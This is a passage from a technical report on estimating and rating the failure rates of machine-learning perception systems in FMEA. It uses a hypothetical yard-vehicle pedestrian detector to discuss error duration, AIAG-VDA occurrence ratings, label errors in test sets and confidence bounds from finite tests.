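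The stopped-car calculation has the same weakness. Salay and colleagues combined the frame misses as if they were independent, then noted that this is reasonable only for typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car in one frame, it will probably miss it in later frames too.

One way to check for the problem is to measure how many frames pass before the first detection. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) starts by assuming that a detector finds an object with the same probability in every frame. If the frames are also independent, the probability of a delay falls exponentially with its length. If the yard detector finds nearly everyone in the first or second frame but takes thirty frames or more for a few people, the frames aren't independent.

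### How long perception errors last in practice

Few published studies measure how long a failure lasts, and most of those cover road driving. Oboril and colleagues ran a laser-based detector on 1.4 hours of recordings (25,200 frames) from the Lyft driving dataset. They assumed the worst case, with the object ahead standing still and the car at the speed limit, and found three misses that could have led to severe or fatal injuries. The misses lasted 17 frames (3.4 seconds) in total, an average of about 1.1 seconds each.

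Oboril and colleagues then divided the 17 frames by the recording time, which gives 12.1 per hour (the paper prints the unit as "errors/second"). If they had counted the three events, the rate would have been 2.1 per hour. They acknowledge that one miss lasting 500 frames and a hundred misses of 5 frames each produce the same frame count, although they differ greatly in practice. Three events are too few to show how durations vary.

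Some errors last much longer. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) shows a phantom object that persisted for 19 seconds and a real vehicle in the car's own lane that a detector missed for about 16 seconds, or about 160 frames at the dataset's 10 frames per second. Even if a detector had a 50% chance of missing the vehicle in each frame, independently of the other frames, the probability of missing it in 160 given frames in a row would be only about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Kaul and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that such errors occur but not how common they are.

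An error can also last a long time without being dangerous. In the 16-second case, the braking the car needed peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s² and fell to zero as both vehicles stopped. Across two datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the criticality thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose. A team that counts every error will therefore overstate the failure rate, perhaps several times over.

*Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) tested whether seven trackers could keep track of a person through gaps in detection. All seven received the same pedestrian detections from 27 test sequences recorded by a mobile robot around people. A tracker succeeded if it kept reporting the person under the same identity and in roughly the right place throughout the gap. After 1.0 second without detections, the best tracker was still succeeding in 45.4% of gaps, the next in 37.0%,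 and each of the other five in less than 1%. A version given the person's true identity and movement reached 86.8%.

These results depend partly on how long each tracker is set to keep reporting an unseen person. The identity requirement is also stricter than a braking function needs, since the yard vehicle should stop for anyone. But the results are too favourable in another respect, because Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados included only gaps that followed at least half a second of continuous detection, which excludes anyone the detector never found. No tracker can bridge a gap before the first detection, and the gaps in the yard detector's 0.4% of encounters are of this kind.

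For such cases, *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a large driving dataset, defines one measure for the time until the first detection and another for the longest gap in a track. If the system never tracks an object, both measures equal the object's whole time in the recording. A person whom the yard detector misses throughout a 3-second encounter would therefore score 3 seconds on each.

Simulations support the emphasis on duration. In car-following tests, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that whether the car avoided a collision depended much more on the longest interval in which it did not detect the vehicle ahead than on the share of time in which it did. Even with a low detection probability, the car could avoid a collision if the intervals without detection were short enough.

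### From encounters to hours

The earlier conversion to an hourly rate also works with the new failure definition:

hourly failure rate = encounters per hour × failure probability per encounter = 2 × 0.004 = 0.008 per hour

The yard vehicle therefore fails to detect a person once every 125 hours on average. The formula requires a traffic figure for that yard, and the 0.4% must be averaged over encounters, not hours. If most people cross at dusk and the detector is worst at dusk, an average over the hours of the day will be too low. The 0.4% and the traffic figure must also use the same definition of an encounter. Three people who walk past together are three encounters here, so the test must also count them as three.

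Some hazards do not arrive as separate demands. A car on a motorway may follow another for an hour, and the danger depends on the distance and speed at each moment. Oboril and colleagues therefore multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision. From drone recordings of German motorways, they put that probability at about 0.2. Their formula treats errors and dangerous situations as independent, which would be wrong at the yard gate, where low sun and the afternoon's foot traffic come together. (Combining a camera with a second sensor raises a similar question about whether both fail at once.)

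Clustering leaves this average unchanged but affects the probability of at least one failure in a given period. For an eight-hour shift, the usual formula 1 − e^(−λt) gives 1 − e^(−0.064), or about 6%. If the detector tends to miss several people in one afternoon and then none for weeks, fewer than 6% of shifts will contain a failure, but those that do will contain several.

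## Rating occurrence from prevention controls in the AIAG-VDA method

Teams in the car industry often assign occurrence ratings without a failure rate. The AIAG-VDA handbook, which the American Automotive Industry Action Group and the German Verband der Automobilindustrie published in 2019, lets a design team rate occurrence by how new the design is and how well its prevention controls predict that the failure cause will not arise. This is useful for products with no field history yet, including most newly trained models. But hardly any measures developers take while building a model predict how often it will be wrong.

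### The ten levels

Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), a training course on the handbook, reproduces the table for design FMEA. Each level describes both the company's experience with the product and its prevention controls, such as design rules, material specifications, lessons from earlier products, simulation and safety margins. The handbook also has an alternative table for teams that can estimate how many items will fail. The last column below gives that table's limits as engineers usually quote them, in incidents per thousand items or vehicles.

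| Rating | Product experience | Prevention controls | Incidents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Technology new everywhere, or uncontrolled operating conditions | Cannot predict field performance, or do not exist | 100 or more |
| 9 | First use of an innovation within the company | Do not target the specific requirements | 50 |
| 8 | First use of an innovation in a new application | Give no reliable indication of field performance | 20 |
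| 7 | New design on similar technology, new application | Give a limited indication | 10 |
| 6 | Similar to earlier designs, changed conditions | Have some ability to prevent the cause | 2 |
| 5 | Proven technology with changed details, or a new design with some relevant tests | Can find deficiencies and give some indication | 0.5 |
| 4 | Almost identical design, short field use | Indicate that the design will probably conform | 0.1 |
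| 3 | Known design with changed details and comparable experience, or a new design that has passed its tests | Predict that the design will conform | 0.01 |
| 2 | Almost identical mature design, long field use | Give confidence that the design will conform | 0.001 or less |
| 1 | Cause impossible by design | Eliminate the failure | None |

Levels 7 to 10 assume that the company has no test experience with the design. The first printing allowed only these four ratings to drop after product validation. The official corrections, listed in the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), allow every rating to drop this way and delete a second alternative table, which converted time-based failure predictions into ratings. Some software still makes that kind of conversion. According to a help page by the vendor DSI, the company's program converts limits in hours into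 a likelihood of failure and then into a ten-point rating, following a US Army manual from 2006.

The handbook replaces the risk priority number with an action priority of high, medium or low, which the team reads from a table. For severity 9 or 10, the table in Omnex's course gives these results:

| Occurrence | Action priority at severity 9–10 |
|---|---|
| 6–10 | High at any detection rating |
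| 4–5 | High, or medium if detection is 1 |
| 2–3 | High if detection is 7–10, medium if 5–6, low if 1–4 |
| 1 | Low |

A high priority obliges the team to improve its controls or document why they are adequate, while action on a low priority is optional. Misses by the invented yard detector have severity 10. At that severity, a dispute over whether occurrence is 7 or 10 does not affect the priority, but reducing occurrence from 4 to 3 can change it from high to low.

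### Frequency in the monitoring supplement

A supplement to the handbook covers monitoring and system response, which is how a vehicle in service detects a fault and responds to it. In this supplement, the team rates the frequency of the cause in the field and the quality of the monitoring instead of occurrence and detection. The frequency rating is 10 if the cause is unacceptably frequent or its frequency is unknown. Lower ratings run from frequent through occasional to rare, and a 1 requires evidence that the cause cannot occur during the vehicle's service life.

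The frequency table suits trained models better than the design table does, because a team without field data starts at 10. But it also lets the team subtract one point if the relevant operating condition makes up less than 10% of operating time, and two points if it makes up less than 1%. Suppose low sun affects the yard gate for one hour in every 24, or about 4% of the time. The team could then subtract a point, even though the detector misses somebody there every afternoon. The discount depends on the share of time, but the number of people who walk through the gate during that hour is what matters.

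According to the corrections from the Japanese Standards Association, monitoring gets a 10, the worst score, if the system does not detect the fault and respond within the fault tolerant time interval. That interval is the shortest time in which a fault can lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. If the interval for the yard vehicle is half a second, a laser scanner that takes 0.8 seconds to stop the vehicle gets a 10, however reliably it detects people.

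### Prevention and detection controls for a model

A detection control finds the cause or the failure before release but does not make the cause less likely. Omnex says that a control that works by detecting the cause belongs in the detection column. For example, a written requirement to record 500 encounters in low sun is a prevention control. If someone later counts the encounters and finds only 60, that count is a detection control. Testing on held-out images is also a detection control, no matter how early it happens.

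Test results can still affect the occurrence rating, because the notes to the table count the results of completed detection controls as experience with the design. The detection rating depends on how well a test can find the failure. A test that found a 0.4% miss rate is relevant product experience, but it hardly supports a lower occurrence rating.

These are the main candidates for prevention controls, with the evidence that a team should have before it lowers a rating:

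| Prevention control | Evidence needed | Related detection control |
|---|---|---|
| Data-coverage requirement | The team set minimum numbers per condition before collection and met them, and models trained on the added data miss fewer people in that condition | Search for gaps in the finished dataset |
| Labelling procedure | Instructions cover the difficult cases, and annotators who follow them label such cases correctly | Audit of finished labels |
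| Augmentation (altered copies of training images, for example with added glare) | Misses fall on real images of the condition, without rising elsewhere | Test on real low-sun recordings |
| Architecture reuse | The weights, camera and operating conditions are also the same or comparable | Regression test against the earlier model |
| Restricted operating conditions | The vehicle enforces the limit automatically, and logs show that it works | Alarm when the vehicle leaves the permitted conditions |

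The effect of better data coverage is harder to predict than that of a hardware control. An engineer who specifies a thicker cable can calculate the reduction in stress, but nobody can calculate how many misses will remain after 500 low-sun encounters are added to the training set. The team has to train the model with and without them and compare the results. It should repeat both versions several times, because chance variation between training runs can be mistaken for an improvement from the new images.

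Labelling needs its own row because more data will not correct a bad instruction. At *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, an online session held by the driverless-vehicle developer Torc, Torc safety engineer Krzysztof Pennar described analyses that list better training data as the remedy whenever a model fails. He said the data may have been right and systematic annotation errors may have caused the failure. If annotators in the yard project never draw boxes around crouching people, another thousand images labelled under the same instruction will teach the model the same mistake.

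Reuse is the easiest control to overrate, because a team may count a well-known network architecture among the "almost identical" designs with field experience that levels 2 and 4 describe. The architecture is only the structure of the calculation, and each training run gives it new weights. Years of use elsewhere can support a low rating for a row about memory overflow or slow processing, but they support one for missed people only if the weights are unchanged and the old and new sites are comparable.

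Restricting the operating conditions has the most predictable effect. Burton expects that many applications will have no convincing safety argument unless developers limit the scenarios or accept that the function is sometimes unavailable. If the yard vehicle automatically stays away from the gate while the sun is low, that cause cannot lead to a miss, and the gate's row could approach a rating of 1, although the general row for unknown causes cannot.

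A yard-vehicle company's first camera detector would probably start with an occurrence rating of 7 or 8. Good coverage and labelling controls, with experiments that show their effect, could justify a 6, which requires "some ability to prevent a failure cause". For a rating below 6, the controls would have to indicate how the finished model will perform, and for that the team depends mainly on tests and field experience.

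### The ML FMEA

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues instead treat model development as a production process with eleven steps, from data requests to feedback from the field, and apply a process FMEA to it. A pre-filled, open-source template lists causes of failure and known remedies for each step. For example, if data collection takes too long, the model may learn from the wrong season, and the remedy is to specify the season, place and time of day in advance.

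The template's single column for best practices and process controls mixes prevention controls, such as representative sampling and standard cleaning procedures, with detection controls, such as validation on a held-out set and testing with real-world data. A team that copies rows into the AIAG-VDA form has to separate the two types, and it should also check whether each remedy fits its cause. For example, the template recommends documenting all transformations as a remedy for inadequate feature engineering (preparing the model's input variables), but documentation helps to trace a mistake and does little to prevent one.

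In this 2025 version, Schmitt and colleagues left the occurrence column "unchanged from standard practice". This creates a problem because factory and training processes have different outputs. In a process FMEA example by Accendo Reliability, a machine hardens steel shafts, and the occurrence rating comes from an estimated 1 failure in 100,000. The training process produces one model per release, so if a developer scales the images wrongly, every copy of that model has the fault. The occurrence rating for "incorrect scaling" could mean the chance that the next training run contains the mistake or the share of the model's later errors that the mistake causes, and these two numbers can be very different.

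At Torc's event, Paul Schmitt said that severity values "cascade down" from the system's FMEA, while occurrence values cascade up. Cascading occurrence values up requires converting a mistake in data preparation into a frequency of missed people, and the 2025 method includes no such conversion. His co-author Bodo Seifert said at the same event that the FMEA does not determine how rigorous the measures have to be. He would start from a system target, for example 10 failures per billion hours, and calculate what the data and the model have to achieve.

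*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a preliminary step for defining the problem and analysing hazards, and another for constructing the ground truth. It also introduces severity, occurrence and detection criteria tailored to machine learning, which according to the abstract resolve ambiguities in the traditional ones. Teams using the occurrence criteria should check which quantity the levels describe. If they describe how likely a step is to go wrong, the rating can guide improvements to the training process, but it cannot be used as the model's miss rate.

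### Counting vehicles or encounters

Once a team has measured a miss rate, it can use the incidents-per-thousand table instead of judging its controls, but it has to be careful about units. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that safety analysis and machine learning both work with probabilities but often define the key concepts differently. Machine-learning engineers usually report errors per input, whereas the handbook's table uses incidents per thousand items or vehicles, and the design FMEA covers the whole design life.

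The hypothetical detector misses 0.4% of people and has 16,000 encounters during its life. If p is the probability of a miss per encounter and N the number of encounters, and if misses are independent, the share of vehicles with at least one miss is

share of affected vehicles = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

Here pN is 0.004 × 16,000 = 64, so practically every vehicle is affected and the rating is 10. Entering the 0.4% miss rate directly would treat each encounter as a separate product and give 4 per thousand, which lies between the limits for 6 and 7.

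The same formula gives the miss rate that a lower rating requires. A 4 corresponds to 0.1 affected vehicles per thousand, or a share of 0.0001:

p ≈ 0.0001 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹

This is about 6 misses per billion encounters, around 640,000 times lower than the detector's current rate. No practical test could demonstrate such a rate directly (a later section covers what a finite test can prove). Even to lower the occurrence rating from 10 to 9, the company would have to bring the share of affected vehicles below 10%, which means fewer than about 1 miss in 150,000 encounters.

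| Misses per encounter | Average misses per vehicle life | Vehicles affected | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 64 | Practically all | 10 |
| 0.04% | 6.4 | 99.8% | 10 |
| 0.004% | 0.64 | 47% | 10 |
| 6 per billion | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 4 |

A hundredfold improvement would therefore leave the rating at 10, even though the vehicle would detect 99 of every 100 people it now fails to detect. The scale was designed for parts that either fail or survive, and it is too coarse for a component that makes thousands of decisions and sometimes gets one wrong. The team should record the measured rate beside the rating so that the worksheet shows the improvement.

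Clustering can change the occurrence rating. If all misses occurred in one of twenty yards with equal numbers of vehicles and encounters, the average miss rate could still be 0.4%. But only 5% of vehicles would ever miss anyone, which corresponds to a rating of 9. The miss rate in that yard would be 8%, so the lower rating would hide the most dangerous site.

### Reading 94% accuracy as a 6% failure rate

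A shortcut for medical devices leads to similar mistakes. *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) advises teams to base occurrence on validation data, so that 94% accuracy means a failure rate of about 6%. It also advises them to consider performance in real use and how often each scenario arises. Even so, subtracting accuracy from 100% is misleading in several ways.

Accuracy combines different kinds of error. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour, and the model gets 60 wrong. Its accuracy is 94% whether it missed all 50 tumours and raised 10 false alarms, or found every tumour and raised 60 false alarms. The miss rate, which is the share of tumours the model missed, is 100% in the first case and zero in the second. For a row about missed tumours, the team needs this rate, which accuracy does not provide.

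The 6% also covers all causes, whereas each FMEA row covers one. If old scanners cause half of the errors, their row should not receive the full 6%. A team that enters 6% in ten rows counts the same errors ten times.

Whether 6% is in the right unit depends on the type of FMEA. In a process FMEA for a hospital's scan workflow, each scan passes through the process once, so a percentage of scans makes sense. In a design FMEA for the device, the relevant period is the device's life. At 6%, a device that processes 20 scans a day would make an average of 1.2 errors a day, so every device would be affected within weeks.

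Ranjith describes a model whose accuracy falls unnoticed from 94% to 87% in six months, which means its error rate more than doubles, from 6% to 13%. On the frequency scales quoted earlier in this report, 6% is already at or near the top. The rating cannot rise on a scale that ends at "above 5%", like that of Mercolli and colleagues.

### Are control-based ratings just opinion?

Critics of FMEA object that its scores are only opinions expressed as numbers. The 2025 review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* describes the risk priority number as dependent on subjective estimates and reports several attempts to score with trained models instead. If such a model is trained on old worksheets, it will reproduce the opinions in them more consistently, which makes ratings easier to compare but adds no evidence about failures.

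The objection has some force for machine learning, because the level descriptions can support very different ratings for the same system. One engineer could rate the yard detector 10, arguing that weather and light make the operating conditions uncontrolled. Another could choose 7 because camera detectors are an established technology and only the application is new. A third could choose 3 because the detector passed its test with 0.4% misses, under the company's limit of 0.5%, and a new design that has passed its tests can be rated 3. With that rating and a detection rating of 4, which a proven pass-fail test could justify, the action priority would be low for a vehicle that misses an average of 64 people during its life.

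The third engineer ignores half of the description, since a 3 also requires prevention controls that predict conformity. But the example shows how a weak acceptance limit can produce a good rating.

Defenders reply that the ratings are only meant to prioritize work. Omnex describes the occurrence number as relative within one FMEA and warns that it may not reflect the actual likelihood. At Torc's event, Jerry Lopez also presented the scores as a way to estimate whether one defect is riskier than another. Informed opinion can be enough for that purpose. A team that knows it has few low-sun images but good labels can decide to collect images first, without knowing the miss rate for either cause. The incidents-per-thousand table would rate both causes 10, so it would not help the team choose between them.

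This reply works as long as the ratings are used only within the worksheet, to set the order of work. But the action priority also determines whether the team has to act at all. At severity 10, an overly optimistic occurrence rating of 3 can make action optional, while exaggerating a 7 to a 10 doesn't change the priority. Teams should therefore require much stronger evidence for ratings of 3 or below than for choosing between higher ones. Mercolli and colleagues prefer assessments based on data but note that robust data are often missing, and they recommend that people from different professions score together.

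For the yard detector, a team can use control-based ratings to compare causes, as long as it names the control and the evidence in each row. But the team has also measured a 0.4% miss rate, which should take precedence over any description of good development practice. If the controls suggest a rating of 3 but the test shows that practically every vehicle will miss people, the team has to raise the rating.

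## Checking the reference labels before counting errors

The yard team can rely on its measured miss rate of 0.4% only if the labels in the test set are correct. If annotators make more mistakes than the detector, most disagreements between the labels and the detector will be labeling errors.

### What label errors do to the measured rate

Suppose annotators watch 10,000 short clips from the hypothetical yard and record whether each one shows a person in the vehicle's path. The detector answers the same yes-or-no question. Let e be the share of clips that the detector gets wrong and l the share that the annotators get wrong. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, this gives:

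observed disagreement = e(1 − l) + l(1 − e)

With a detector error rate of e = 0.4% and a label error rate of l = 1%, the detector and the labels disagree on 0.396% + 0.996%, or 1.39%, of cases. An analyst who takes the labels as correct would report an error rate more than three times the true one. A perfect detector would still have a measured error rate of 1%, and halving the detector's errors would only lower the measured rate from 1.39% to 1.20%.

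An analyst who knows l can solve the equation for e:

e = (observed disagreement − l) ÷ (1 − 2l)

The result is very sensitive to l. If the team knows only that l lies between 0.8% and 1.2%, e can be anything from about 0.6% down to 0.2%. Over the vehicle's 16,000 encounters, that means between 96 and 32 missed people. Measuring l more precisely takes a large audit. For *CROWD* (2026), a dataset of dashcam recordings, a reviewer checked the boundaries of 225 video segments and found no errors, but the 95% interval for the error rate (explained in the next section) reached 1.7%. To measure a label error of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, the yard team would have to check about 9,500 labels. That is nearly every clip, so the team could simply correct the labels.

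The formula also assumes that annotators and detector fail on different clips, but both may overlook somebody crouching in shadow. If c is the share of clips that both get wrong, the general formula is:

observed disagreement = e + l − 2c

Suppose the detector gets 40 clips wrong and the annotators get 100 wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. The detector and the annotators then disagree on 100 clips, or 1%. An analyst who knows that l is 1% and assumes the errors are independent would calculate that e is zero, although the detector made 40 errors.

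For the worksheet row about missed people, the type of label error also matters, because testers calculate the miss rate only from clips labelled as containing a person. Suppose 1,000 of the clips contain one and the detector misses 4. If the annotators overlook 10 people at random, the measured miss rate stays at about 0.4%, and about 10 correct detections are counted as false alarms. But if they overlook 2 of the 4 people the detector missed, the measured rate falls to 0.2%. Labelling people who are not there raises the rate. If annotators mark a person in 9 of the 9,000 empty clips, perhaps because a box stayed in place after somebody walked away, the detector appears to miss about 13 people instead of 4, and the measured rate rises to 1.3%.

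### How often labels are wrong

The best-known count of label errors is in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A model estimated the probability of every possible class for each example, and an algorithm flagged the examples whose given labels looked least plausible. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged example or, for the two largest datasets, each one in a random sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

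On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors. Error rates ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of drawings, and averaged 3.3%. The workers confirmed label errors in 2,916 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, or 5.8%. These error rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm had not flagged.

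Northcutt and colleagues also found evidence that models can share the annotators' errors. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. A model trained on labels produced in the same way as the test labels can learn the annotators' habits, and the test then marks it correct when it repeats their mistakes.

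Most of those test sets need only one label per example. A detection dataset needs a box around every object, so annotators can also leave objects out. For *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a driving dataset. They had several people search each image for humans, then used at least 22 responses per box to decide whether it contained a real human who was standing or walking. The original annotations contained 896 pedestrians. Under the study's default criteria, the original annotators had overlooked another 228 and drawn badly fitting boxes around 156. Depending on the criteria, missing and badly fitting boxes made up between 18% and 49% of the total.

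*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit of four datasets and many types of object. Missing boxes were the most common error in the original labels, while wrong classes were rare. The table gives the number of missing objects as a percentage of the original labels, first for every object that annotators probably recognised and then only for clear objects at least 40 pixels tall.

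| Dataset | Missing, all sizes | Missing, large and clear only |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% |

Much of the first column reflects labelling rules rather than carelessness. For example, KITTI's original annotators had marked some regions as "don't care", and the new audit counted the objects in them. The second column is more relevant to braking, since a person near the vehicle fills many pixels, but even 2.4% is six times the yard detector's miss rate. Experts who searched samples of the images again estimated that even the new labels missed between 3.8% and 11.6% of visible objects, depending on the dataset.

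Correcting the labels raised some models' scores and lowered others'. On KITTI, the average precision of a detector trained on the original labels fell from 78.5 to 27.3, on a 100-point scale that reflects both misses and false alarms. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects named in text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because many of its supposed false alarms were unlabeled real objects. Penquitt and colleagues report that model rankings stayed largely stable across the datasets, but these two models switched order on KITTI.

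Labels can also put an object in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) examines boxes that annotators fitted to measurements from lidar, a rotating laser scanner. A scan takes about 100 milliseconds, and a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. The annotators often placed the box where the car was when the laser hit it, instead of where the car was at the time given in the label. In 30 recorded sequences, ten of which the researchers chose for their fast traffic, boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. The error grew with speed and lay mostly along the direction of travel.

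Justo Miro and colleagues added random displacements to a dataset's test labels to see whether errors of this size matter. One detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a bigger change than its lead over the previous best model. Real timing errors can probably be more misleading than this test suggests, because they are not random, and a detector trained on boxes with the same offset can learn to reproduce it. The effect would be small in the yard, because somebody walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 15 centimetres during a scan.

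### Wrong labels and disputed cases

Some label "errors" are cases on which competent people disagree. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 errors in ImageNet, but most workers accepted the suggested label as a replacement in only 1,428 of them. In 597 cases most workers thought both the given and the suggested label applied, in 293 most thought neither did, and in 598 there was no majority. In the IMDB test set of film reviews, workers failed to reach a majority on 552 of 725 errors.

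A soft label records such disagreement as a probability, based on the share of annotators who chose each answer. In the 2025 KITTI audit, Penquitt and colleagues counted 228 overlooked pedestrians when they required a probability of at least 0.5 that the box contained a pedestrian, and 97 when they required 0.8. There was therefore some doubt about more than half of the 228.

The yard team should find out why its annotators disagree. They may lack a rule for somebody sitting in an open cab or standing with one foot in the path. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists ambiguous guidelines for partly hidden objects among the causes of inaccurate boxes, along with annotator fatigue and unstable software. When no rule covers a case, neither answer is wrong, and the team should write a rule based on what the vehicle has to brake for.

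A dark shape beside a trailer is different, because a person either was or wasn't there and the image doesn't show which. If the team drops such clips from the test as ambiguous, it removes the conditions in which the detector is probably weakest. The team should look for other evidence, such as the frames before and after or another sensor's recording. If none exists, it can calculate the miss rate with and without the disputed people and use the higher figure for the worksheet.

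### Which labels to check again

Checking only the clips on which the detector and label disagree takes less work, but it biases the measured error rate downward. The team has already counted every disagreement as a detector error, so the reviewer can remove errors from the count but never add any. In the example with shared errors, a perfect reviewer would check 100 disagreements, clear the detector in 80 and confirm 20 errors. The measured rate would be 0.2%, half the true rate, because the other 20 errors are in clips on which the detector and label agree, which the reviewer never checks.

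Medical statisticians face this problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect standard. In its 2003 draft of *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration said that resolving only the disagreements between the two was inadequate on its own, according to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*.

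A second detector finds only some of the missing labels. In their 2025 audit, Penquitt and colleagues knew of 330 missing or badly fitting boxes around clearly recognisable pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall. One detector proposed boxes for 186 of them and another for 260. A reviewer who relied on the weaker detector would have missed 44%, or up to 66% if small pedestrians were included.

A better design, which *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits to a 1998 suggestion by Meier, is to re-check all disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. That paper provides a way to calculate the error rates and their confidence intervals without assuming that the two methods err independently. The estimate itself is simple:

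model errors ≈ errors confirmed among disagreements + number of agreements × share of errors in the agreement sample

In the yard example, 20 errors are hidden among 9,900 agreements. A random tenth of these agreements, 990 clips, would contain 2 of the errors on average. With 2 found, the estimate is 20 + 9,900 × 2/990 = 40 errors, which is correct. But because so few errors are hidden, the sample has about a 12% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate falls back to 0.2%. The team can reduce this risk by sampling more heavily from dusk, low sun and cluttered areas, as long as it weights each group by its actual share of the agreements.

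Reviewers should not see the old label or the detector's answer before choosing their own. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a proposed class for kitchen objects in COCO raised that class's probability by 16.8 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced this gap to 7.2 points. They found no such bias on KITTI, so a team should measure the effect on its own images.

### More annotators or another sensor

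A majority vote of three annotators who each mislabel 1% of the clips would be wrong in only about 0.03% if their errors were independent. That would be accurate enough to measure a miss rate of 0.4%, but three people looking at the same dark image are unlikely to err independently. Label quality also depends on the question asked. In the 2025 audit, asking 11 people "Is the object a pedestrian?" took about 38 seconds of work per box and introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed. Penquitt and colleagues got better labels by asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and by collecting more answers for disputed boxes. With all refinements, the time rose to about 125 seconds per box.

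Adding annotators cannot recover what the camera did not record. A laser scanner provides its own light, so it may be largely unaffected by low sun that hides a person from the camera. A trailer still blocks the scanner, though, and the scanner's timing can shift positions, as in the driving datasets. In staged tests, volunteers could carry positioning devices, which would show where they were even when no sensor detected them. For ordinary traffic, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes reference data as expensive, because testers need a very capable reference sensor and still have to label some of the data by hand.

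### Estimating error rates without reference labels

To avoid this cost, Berk and his co-authors estimate error rates by comparing a vehicle's own sensors with one another. For each moment, every sensor reports whether there is an object in a chosen area. Nobody knows the truth, but the model assumes that an object is present with some probability p, and that each sensor has its own probability of detecting a real object and of reporting one that isn't there. The probability of any combination of reports is then:

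P(reports) = p × P(reports if object present) + (1 − p) × P(reports if no object present)

A statistical procedure finds the values that best fit how often each combination occurs. Two sensors are not enough without further information, because they produce four combinations whose frequencies must add up to 100%, which gives only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three sensors with independent errors give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough but leaves none for checking whether the errors are independent. Five sensors give 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, and the analyst can use some of the surplus to model how the sensors fail together.

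The estimated miss rate depends on that part of the model. Suppose 10,000 people cross the yard vehicle's path. The camera misses 40, a laser scanner misses 100, and 20 of these are the same people. If an analyst treats the scanner's detections as a random sample of people, the camera misses 20 of the 9,900 in the sample, so its estimated miss rate is again 0.2% instead of the true 0.4%. The data contain no record of the 20 people whom both sensors missed.

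*Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) showed with synthetic data that the method finds the correct error rates if the model of shared errors is adequate. The paper names checking that model without reference truth as the main challenge. Tests on real data have given rougher results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) compared the estimates for five sensors with labelled data and found that they matched only in order of magnitude. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used the Waymo driving dataset and got close estimates with only some parameter settings.

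An estimate of this quality cannot show whether the yard detector's miss rate is 0.4% or above the company's limit of 0.5%. It could still be useful once many vehicles are in service and nobody can label all their recordings, because the team could start with the recordings where disagreement between camera and scanner suddenly rises.

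## Bounding an error rate from a finite test set

Even with perfect labels, a measured miss rate depends partly on chance. Suppose the yard detector's 0.4% comes from 12 misses in 3,000 encounters. Another 3,000 encounters in the same yard might produce 8 misses or 17. The company's limit is 0.5%, so the team needs an upper bound on the true rate as well as the measured rate.

### When a test finds no failures

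The calculation is easiest if the detector misses nobody. If p is the true probability of a miss per encounter, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Analysts usually rule out any p that would have given such a perfect result less than a 5% chance, so the upper limit is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

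p ≈ 3/n

No misses in 3,000 encounters therefore gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a series of operations without a particular complication as proof that it never happens.

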